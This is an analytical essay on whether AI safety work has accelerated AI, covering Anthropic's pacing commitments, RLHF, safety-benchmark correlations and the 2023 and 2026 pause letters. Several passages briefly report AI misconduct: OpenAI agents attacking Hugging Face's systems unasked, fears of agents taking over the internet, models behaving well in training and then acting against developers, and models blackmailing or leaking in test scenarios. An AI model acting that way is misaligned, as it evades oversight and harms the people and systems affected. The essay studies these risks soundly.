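In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The statement also expressed a looser intention to be careful about demonstrations, but it contained no promise to stay behind the frontier.

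Many people came away with the stronger impression that Anthropic would stay behind the leading developers. In a comment on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the statement, one reader recalled an employee explaining that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the very front, to avoid making the race worse. Others who had talked with its leaders understood that it would release only second-best models. Some employees have since replied that this described the company's priorities at the time and was never a commitment. The dispute is hard to settle without a written promise, but the impression probably helped Anthropic win support from people who would not have backed an ordinary competitor.

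The policy, whatever it had been, did not last. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of promises that the campaign group ControlAI considers broken, contrasts the earlier position with the 2024 launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic announced that the model "raises the industry bar for intelligence" and outperformed competitors on many tests.

Anthropic made a firmer commitment about dangerous models in September 2023, when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made further development depend on adequate safeguards. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West summarises the policy as a pledge to stop building tools if the company believed their capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them. Early in 2026 the company withdrew the part of the pledge that mattered most for the pace of development. *The Anthropic–OpenAI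 feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model simply because it did not yet know how to make it safe.

Goldman attributes the change to competition. The change is reasonable if one expects rivals to cancel most of the delay from a single company's pause. But it also removed a commitment that would have slowed Anthropic in the situation its founders had warned about.

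A few months later, the company began calling for a way to slow all developers together. In June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz (2026) reported that Clark compared the situation to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. By then Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of development.

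Amodei (2026) made his own appeal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. First, he argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

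He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting such evaluators. Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

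Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes harm more likely but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it. A slowdown that preserves the companies' current ranking benefits whoever is ahead. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the rules, but it does not show that slower development would be a mistake.

Amodei also argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the months lost to ChatGPT's early launch would have been of little direct use to safety researchers. The loss would matter mainly if the launch also brought forward the systems he worries about now, leaving governments and the public less time to prepare.

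In October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). On 30 November, four years to the day after ChatGPT's launch, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

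If a rival is only a month behind, though, a six-week delay at one company delays the frontier by only about a month, and the rival takes the lead. The frontier could slow by more if other companies delayed their models too, and by less if they saw a chance to overtake.

Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period: for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law might require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. At 14 days each, the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to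 Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the direction but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes any adequate slowdown will probably need an international agreement.

### The critics, and two different replies

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote one of the most detailed attacks on Anthropic. He argued that its founders had sped up AI twice. At OpenAI they scaled up the GPT models and published the results, which showed other laboratories how to follow. Then they started Anthropic, which presented itself as putting safety first but competed on capabilities. He believes each step shortened the time to advanced AI so much that nothing else the founders did could make up for it.

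Ellen's evidence is better for the years at OpenAI. Google's executives did not greatly increase their investment in language models after GPT-3, though their head of AI research pressed them to, and they declared an emergency only after ChatGPT launched. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Even if he is right, most of that acceleration came before Anthropic existed. When Ellen reviewed Anthropic's own releases up to 2025, he found no major advance beyond what competitors already had. He also acknowledged that he was arguing one side. His charge against Anthropic was stronger by late 2026, once the company had taken the lead.

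By then some of Anthropic's own people were making similar criticisms. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 because he thought that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. Joe Benton, who had worked on one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If the companies could easily replace those who left, the work would go on at nearly the same speed with fewer people inside to object, but if they couldn't, the departures would slow both the building of more capable models and the safety work.

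Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, denies that his own investment sped up AI development. Critics often ask why someone so worried about AI would invest in it, and he answers that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He thinks that if he and other safety-minded investors had refused, venture capitalists would have supplied the same amount, perhaps at a better price for the founders. By investing, he made money that he could spend on AI safety.

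This is plausible, given how easily other people who left OpenAI found backers, but it shows at most that Tallinn's money made no difference to the pace of AI development, not that Anthropic made none. The more certain it is that the company would have existed anyway, the less the investors' caution tells us about the company's effect. Tallinn grants that he may have contributed more than money. Having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and he worried at the time that investing would signal approval. He also accepts that the criticism has some force if one treats his choice as a policy that many similar people follow. Each safety-minded investor can be right that someone else would provide the money, yet together they, and the engineers who trusted their judgment, give a new company a better start than it would have had.

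Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argues that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", was worth it. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and Anthropic's practices put pressure on them because good researchers want to work for a responsible company. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

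There is some evidence that competition with Anthropic has raised safety standards at other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both produced similar policies soon after Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Altman agreed to outside evaluators within hours of Amodei's appeal. But public pressure may explain some of this, since governments were asking companies for scaling policies ahead of a summit in 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI had just had a serious incident. Competition has also lowered standards by weakening Anthropic's own policy.

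Amodei also argues that stopping is impossible because authoritarian states would build AI first. This is closer to Tallinn's reply, since it implies that restraint by Anthropic would not have prevented powerful AI. It is weaker as an argument that Anthropic did not change the timing. If the main American companies are a few months apart and China is further behind, one more leading company can make a system arrive months earlier, even if nobody could have prevented it permanently.

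In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety standards it sets are badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This concession matters because Anthropic could have stayed close behind the leaders, as many of its early supporters thought it would, with models good enough for research and a smaller effect on its rivals. To justify leading, Amodei would have to show that it has improved other companies' safety more than following would have, and by enough to make up for the extra speed it has added to AI development.

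## Research on human feedback and the making of usable chatbots

Amodei's "race to the top" relies on safety techniques spreading between companies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had already spread this way. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, developed it partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue goals people did not intend. It then helped turn language models into products the public could use. Critics argue that alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend, removed the main obstacle to selling the technology.

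### How RLHF works

After pretraining, a language model continues a text in whatever way seems likely, which may not be what the user wants. In an example from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), GPT-3 received a request in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It responded with three more story assignments, none about a frog.

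People can usually tell which of two stories is better, even though nobody knows how to write a formula that scores stories. RLHF uses such judgments to train language models. People compare two outputs and choose the one they prefer, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score that predicts their choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model scores most of the outputs, people need to look at only a small share of them.

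If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If the person chooses A, training widens the gap between the scores a little, but if the person chooses B, training makes a larger correction in the other direction because the prediction was further off. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Chess ratings use a similar method to predict the chance that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

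### From a backflip to InstructGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make.

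The researchers also used tasks that already had a scoring formula, which they hid from the system during training. On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the formula. The Atari results were mixed, and with human feedback the system never got past the first level of one game. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

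Human judgment had become cheap enough to use in training. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 human comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors helped write prompts and wrote good answers, which gave OpenAI about 13,000 examples for GPT-3 to imitate through ordinary fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs for training the reward model. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

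Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contained all the facts the model needed.

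The small model was not more capable than GPT-3 in every sense. Raters judged how well the answers served OpenAI's customers, most of whom wanted help with writing and brainstorming. RLHF lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the last stage of training. RLHF seems mainly to have made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use.

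A company selling access to a model would have had good reason to adopt RLHF even if it had no interest in safety. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The paper reported that RLHF made models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase", and concluded that alignment was a better investment than larger models, at least for what OpenAI's customers wanted.

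The safety benefits were real but limited. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for respectful language, but much more when asked for toxic language. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful. OpenAI didn't tell them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first until the final evaluations.

### Would chatbots have sold without it?

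Paul Christiano, who had led much of this work before leaving OpenAI in 2021, defended it two months after ChatGPT's launch. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, that others would have developed it once it did, and that its safety benefits outweighed a small speed-up in AI development. One critic replied in the comments that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

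That was an overstatement. As Christiano pointed out, OpenAI had also improved the underlying model considerably since 2020, designed ChatGPT for conversation, and made it easy for anyone to try. RLHF could still have been essential, but that depends partly on whether fine-tuning on good examples would have worked nearly as well, as Christiano believed it would.

In the InstructGPT experiment, raters preferred the full RLHF model to the 175-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning about 73% of the time. The fine-tuned model still did better than GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and more or better examples might have narrowed its gap with the RLHF model.

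OpenAI trained its commercial model text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. The older model also depended on human ratings, so the comparison provides little evidence about what would have happened if nobody had worked on human feedback.

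For a company whose chatbot has millions of users, the worst answers may also matter more than average quality, and the critic thought RLHF was much better at preventing them. He cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which alarmed users with hostile messages in February 2023. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". But he was an outsider guessing about the training, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the fine-tuning badly. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably have produced a chatbot that people wanted to use, though cautious companies might have taken longer to release one.

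### Would someone else have developed it?

The basic idea predated 2017. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were following the same approach as a 2012 paper by other researchers, who had tested it on much simpler problems. Christiano's group made it work with modern neural networks. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. He also thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning.

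The critic was unconvinced. He replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. The critic also knew of no other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many staff had come from OpenAI.

Getting RLHF to work on language models took a long time, even for people who were trying to do it. Christiano tried a prototype in mid-2017, before the transformer was available, and it was not promising enough to scale up. He planned a fuller version by mid-2018, but it took about two and a half times as long as he expected. A company starting in 2022 would probably have moved faster because it would have had better models and more money, but a delay of several months to perhaps two years still seems plausible for RLHF itself. The delay to a popular chatbot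 would have been shorter because fine-tuning was available.

Even if others would soon have developed RLHF, that does not show that developing it early was a good idea. If someone else would have developed it a year later, the original researchers brought both its commercial and safety benefits forward by a year. Christiano accepted this and argued that the safety benefits were larger.

### Were the safety gains worth it?

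Christiano never expected simple RLHF to control very advanced AI. People cannot reliably rate actions whose consequences they do not understand, and an AI system might behave well in training and act against its developers later. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could study these harder problems. Proposed solutions such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same tools. RLHF also lets researchers create realistic examples of an AI system misleading the people who rate it.

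In the comments, however, he conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument that his work had made little difference. It also weakens his defence, because having RLHF early was worth less if researchers could not yet build on it.

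Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have caused a kind of overhang, in which people underestimated what language models could do and progress was more sudden once they found out. One commenter replied that it would be better to use the extra time to decide not to rush. Who is right depends on whether anyone would have used that time. Few governments paid much attention to AI risk before ChatGPT, so an extra year before its release might have achieved little.

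Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the acceleration than about whether it was acceptable. The critic thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano first found this unreasonable, but was probably happy to agree once he learned that the critic estimated total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase 2% to 5%. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that releasing ChatGPT brought it forward by one to four weeks in total. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would mean RLHF brought AGI forward by at least one to two months.

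These are guesses from early 2023, and they leave out reasoning models, which came later and may matter more. Those models also depend on reinforcement learning, though much of it uses answers a computer can check instead of human preferences. If RLHF gave OpenAI the tools and experience to build them sooner, it sped up the frontier by more than either estimate. The effect could also be small, since specialists such as Schulman had their own reasons to combine reinforcement learning with language models.

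RLHF therefore probably brought usable chatbots forward by some months and the frontier by less. It was not an attempt to delay anything, so even a small acceleration counts as a backfire. But Christiano may be right that RLHF was only a minor part of how safety-minded researchers sped up AI. He thought the better criticism was that they had helped train large language models at all.

### Safety research that also raises capabilities

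Other alignment work has had similar side effects. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper that found alignment training made large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. If an alignment technique also improves the product, competition encourages companies to adopt it. Adoption is good for safety if the technique works, but it also gives companies a better product to sell.

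Some safety techniques avoid this problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes improving a model's behaviour by adding synthetic text to its pretraining data, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Developers might adopt this method because they give up little by using it, and it gives them no obvious commercial advantage. "Unlearning" removes dangerous knowledge from a model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current methods make models safer but sacrifice some beneficial uses of the same knowledge. Unlearning is unlikely to speed up AI, but companies have less reason to use it unless customers or regulators insist.

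In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) objects to much alignment work on broader grounds. He thinks the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people to create dangerous technologies, even if it stayed under human control. He argues that making AI more obedient does nothing about that danger and that much alignment work brings it closer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the related concern that some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. InstructGPT's tendency to write toxic text on request is a mild example. The paper recommends that alignment researchers include a short assessment of this risk when they publish. A technique could increase the risk of misuse, though, without making any capability arrive sooner.

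### How far safety scores follow general ability

When safety tests partly measure capability, it is hard to tell how much safety research raises capabilities. To examine this overlap, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score lower on the safety tests.

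| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
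| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured general ability or computing power. A company could train a larger model, score better on those tests, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work, so money meant for safety could directly speed up AI development.

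The MT-Bench result is the most relevant to RLHF, because both use human preferences as the standard for a good answer. People tend to prefer the answers of more capable models, so training models to please people will often improve companies' products. The same study found that some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench. This fits Christiano's view that the quality of the underlying model mattered more than his critics acknowledged.

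But a high correlation does not show that research on a safety problem speeds up AI. Larger models may repeat fewer misconceptions because they have learned more facts, while a technique that reduces misconceptions in one model may leave its other abilities unchanged. Ren and colleagues instead conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve. Doing so would probably also reduce acceleration, because companies already have commercial reasons to work on the others.

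More recent work suggests caution about individual correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores rose with general knowledge when the researchers counted both correct alarms and correct all-clears (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly at all when they counted only correct all-clears (0.16). The second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests also disappeared as they went from seven models to 18.

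Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so greater capability did not improve every kind of behaviour.

To find out whether a technique raises capabilities, researchers need to test the same model before and after applying it. The InstructGPT study did this with GPT-3 and found that RLHF roughly doubled how often the model gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, slightly lowered some reading and translation scores, and made people like the answers much more. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such comparisons, because in other areas researchers have gradually gone back to using safety scores that rise with capability.

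## The 2023 pause letter and what a real pause would do

Unlike most researchers who worked on human feedback, the organisers of an open letter in March 2023 were trying to slow AI down. No developer did what they asked. Some critics think the letter sped AI up anyway, by advertising the technology or by turning people against caution. Others think obeying it would have made AI more dangerous. An appeal that developers ignore can affect AI development only through publicity and politics. A real pause would also change what happens to the chips, money and researchers that would have gone into the next model.

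### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first thousand or so to sign. A year later, more than 30,000 people had signed, according to *The Pause Letter* by the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024).

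Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that developers were still moving ahead rapidly six months after the letter. But the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI, and American voters were expressing theirs in polls. The White House had persuaded companies to make voluntary safety commitments, which Aguirre thought were far too weak. He had more hope for Britain's upcoming summit. He also pointed out that China required approval before companies could release chatbots, which showed that governments could slow releases if they wanted to.

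A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments had also become more active. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to this, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention to AI.

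### Did the letter speed anything up?

One criticism of the letter is that it gave AI companies free advertising. Axios reported that some critics of the AI industry accused the signers of hype for exaggerating what language models could do. Anyone who heard that GPT-4 was too powerful to improve on without a six-month break might conclude that it was worth buying, or that its makers were worth investing in. The same mechanism helped DeepMind raise money from Musk in 2012, when few investors had thought about advanced AI. But by March 2023, investors had been focused on AI for months because of ChatGPT's success, so few of them can have learned anything new from the letter.

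Critics also accuse the signers of wanting time to catch up. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter appeared, and he announced it publicly in July. He may have sincerely feared AI, as he seems to have when he helped start OpenAI, but he also stood to gain if OpenAI stopped. So did every company that was behind, because the signers objected only to training models more powerful than GPT-4, and a laboratory with a weaker model could have kept working until it caught up.

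Nobody paused, so nobody gained any time. The letter did not cause the founding of xAI, which already existed. If OpenAI had stopped, its rivals would have been catching up with a frontier that was not advancing. They might have raced harder after the pause, but during those six months it would have delayed the most capable systems.

The last criticism is that the letter hardened opposition to slowing down. Reid Hoffman, by then a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote it were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. "It hurts the cause," he said. Hoffman had a company to protect, but he may be right about how developers felt. But developers who were never going to pause could not have become much less willing to. Any real harm would have come later, if the letter made companies or politicians resist rules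 they would otherwise have accepted, though governments mostly moved towards more regulation over the following year.

There is no good evidence that the letter changed investment or release dates. Insiders have described how OpenAI came to rush out ChatGPT, but there is no comparable public account of a company moving a launch or an investor committing money because of the letter. Aguirre said that companies sped up afterwards, but that doesn't show the letter caused it, and he offered it as proof that they had ignored him.

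The letter probably caused no delay in its first year, so even a slight acceleration would mean it backfired. The strongest fair claim is that it may have sped AI up by an amount too small to detect. Obeying it might not have set OpenAI back much, since Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. Google was already training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and would have been set back more if Gemini exceeded the letter's limit, which was any system more powerful than GPT-4.

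### A letter from inside the companies

The next big appeal came from employees of frontier AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026 with 1,224 signatures. Willison (2026) soon afterwards gave the number as 1,324. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published in his newsletter, thezvi.

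The signers in 2023 wanted laboratories to stop at once, while the employees wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing down, without saying when to use it. This made their letter easier to sign. Its signers included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

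Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the letter was far too soft. He compared it to engineers announcing that their bridge could greatly improve commutes but that success was not guaranteed, when some experts expected the bridge to collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was weak but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer prominent signatories.

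The publicity from this appeal could also backfire. When senior scientists announce that AI may soon do AI research, foreign governments may take this as a reason to build it first. In June, after Anthropic called for the option of a pause, an analyst who posts as Serenity wrote that such statements would encourage every country to start investing in AI, according to 龙 in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. Serenity gave no figures, and most large countries were already investing in AI by 2026.

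More has happened since this letter than after the first. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks, in September Amodei called for the whole field to slow down, and in November Pachocki proposed common limits on frontier models. But the letter is only one possible cause. A week before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which would have alarmed the same people anyway.

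Development did not stop either. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above the company's best released model. The signers had appealed to the US government. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered in September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

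### Belrose's case against a pause

Six months after the 2023 letter, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in an online debate that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. Instead of the pause campaigners wanted, she expected governments to adopt one that covered only some countries and restricted software but not chips.

Her first premise is that AI development would move to places without a pause. Every country has economic and military reasons to refuse a pause, or to sign up and cheat. If only some Western countries stopped, the researchers least worried about safety would take jobs elsewhere. Some companies would secretly rent computers abroad, and others would exploit the definition of a banned model. Governments outside the pause would invest more while they had a chance to get ahead. Less careful developers would therefore end up closer to the lead.

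A critic who had written another essay for the debate called this a straw man. He wanted countries to start monitoring large computing clusters and restricting dangerous models as a stop-gap while they negotiated an international agreement. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not get other countries to join, and that if too few did, the result would be either the partial pause she feared or no pause at all.

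They also disagreed about precedents. The critic pointed out that treaties had kept nuclear weapons mostly contained. Another commenter replied that the powerful countries had kept theirs, and that nobody had effectively banned a powerful, profitable technology in 150 years. The critic then cited the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and human cloning. Neither is a close match, because industry found substitutes for the chemicals and cloning people never promised a military advantage. Bessent's answer suggests that Belrose was right about how governments would see a pause, at least while each side believes the other would carry on. In June 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro gave another reason for pessimism, which 龙 quotes. They said that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country that cheats may inherit the lead.

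Belrose assumed, however, that capabilities in countries outside the pause would keep improving "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace", and she did not claim that shifting the work would make AI arrive sooner. If that assumption is right, the reactions cancel only part of the delay, and rebound is below 100%. She worried about who would build advanced AI and how carefully, and these problems could make a pause a mistake even if it slowed development.

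Her second premise is that alignment research would stall. Researchers make progress by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause in 2023 would have limited them to models like GPT-4. Belrose cited the years before GPT-3, when safety researchers had no general-purpose systems to study and produced mostly theory. She considered most of that theory useless or misleading. The critic answered that several people had already questioned whether alignment research needs larger models. A pause also leaves researchers with the models already built, and in 2023 they had hardly begun to understand GPT-4.

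The premise is a better argument against the pause proposed in 2023 than against a later one. Amodei's point about the weak models of 2023 supports Belrose, but by 2026 researchers had much more to study. One person whom thezvi quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers. He thought an extra six months might now decide how things turn out.

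Belrose's third premise is that a compute overhang would build up, because chips would keep improving during the pause. She estimated that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. A sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended would leave people little time to notice and fix problems, and she thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such jumps. The critic agreed that pausing and then removing all limits would make a jump more likely, but said nobody was proposing that. Belrose doubted that governments would manage to lift the limits gradually, because countries that were catching up would put pressure on them.

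She also objected that enforcing an effective pause worldwide might require a global authority powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny. People who share this fear have a reason to oppose a pause no matter how much time it gains.

### The overhang in numbers

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs would grow fourfold a year, but governments freeze it at 1 unit for a year. Without the freeze, the largest run would use 4 units by the end of that year. If chipmakers and data centre builders carry on as before, the chips for a 4-unit run will be ready when the freeze ends. Developers can then jump from 1 unit to 4 immediately, but that only takes them back to where they would have been without the freeze.

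AI arrives early only if the jump overshoots the old path. The table compares a full catch-up with two other outcomes. In one, chip investment falls during the freeze, so only 2 units are available at the end. In the other, the freeze prompts extra investment and developers jump to 6 units. In all three cases, growth then returns to fourfold a year.

| Time since the freeze began | No freeze | Full catch-up | Investment falls | Overshoot |
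|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year, just before it ends | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year, just after it ends | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 years | 16 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 years | 64 | 64 | 32 | 96 |

Without the freeze, a capability that needs a 16-unit run would arrive after two years. With full catch-up it still arrives on time, with lower investment it arrives six months late, and with the overshoot it arrives about three and a half months early. If the freeze would have delayed the whole path by 12 months had nobody reacted, rebound is 100%, 50% and 129% respectively, so only the overshoot is a backfire.

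A capability that needs only 2 units would arrive after six months without the freeze and after twelve with it, whichever of the three outcomes follows. So a pause delays the systems that were due during it, even if it makes later ones arrive sooner. Someone who thinks the next generation of models is the dangerous one could accept an overshoot that someone worried about the following generation would reject.

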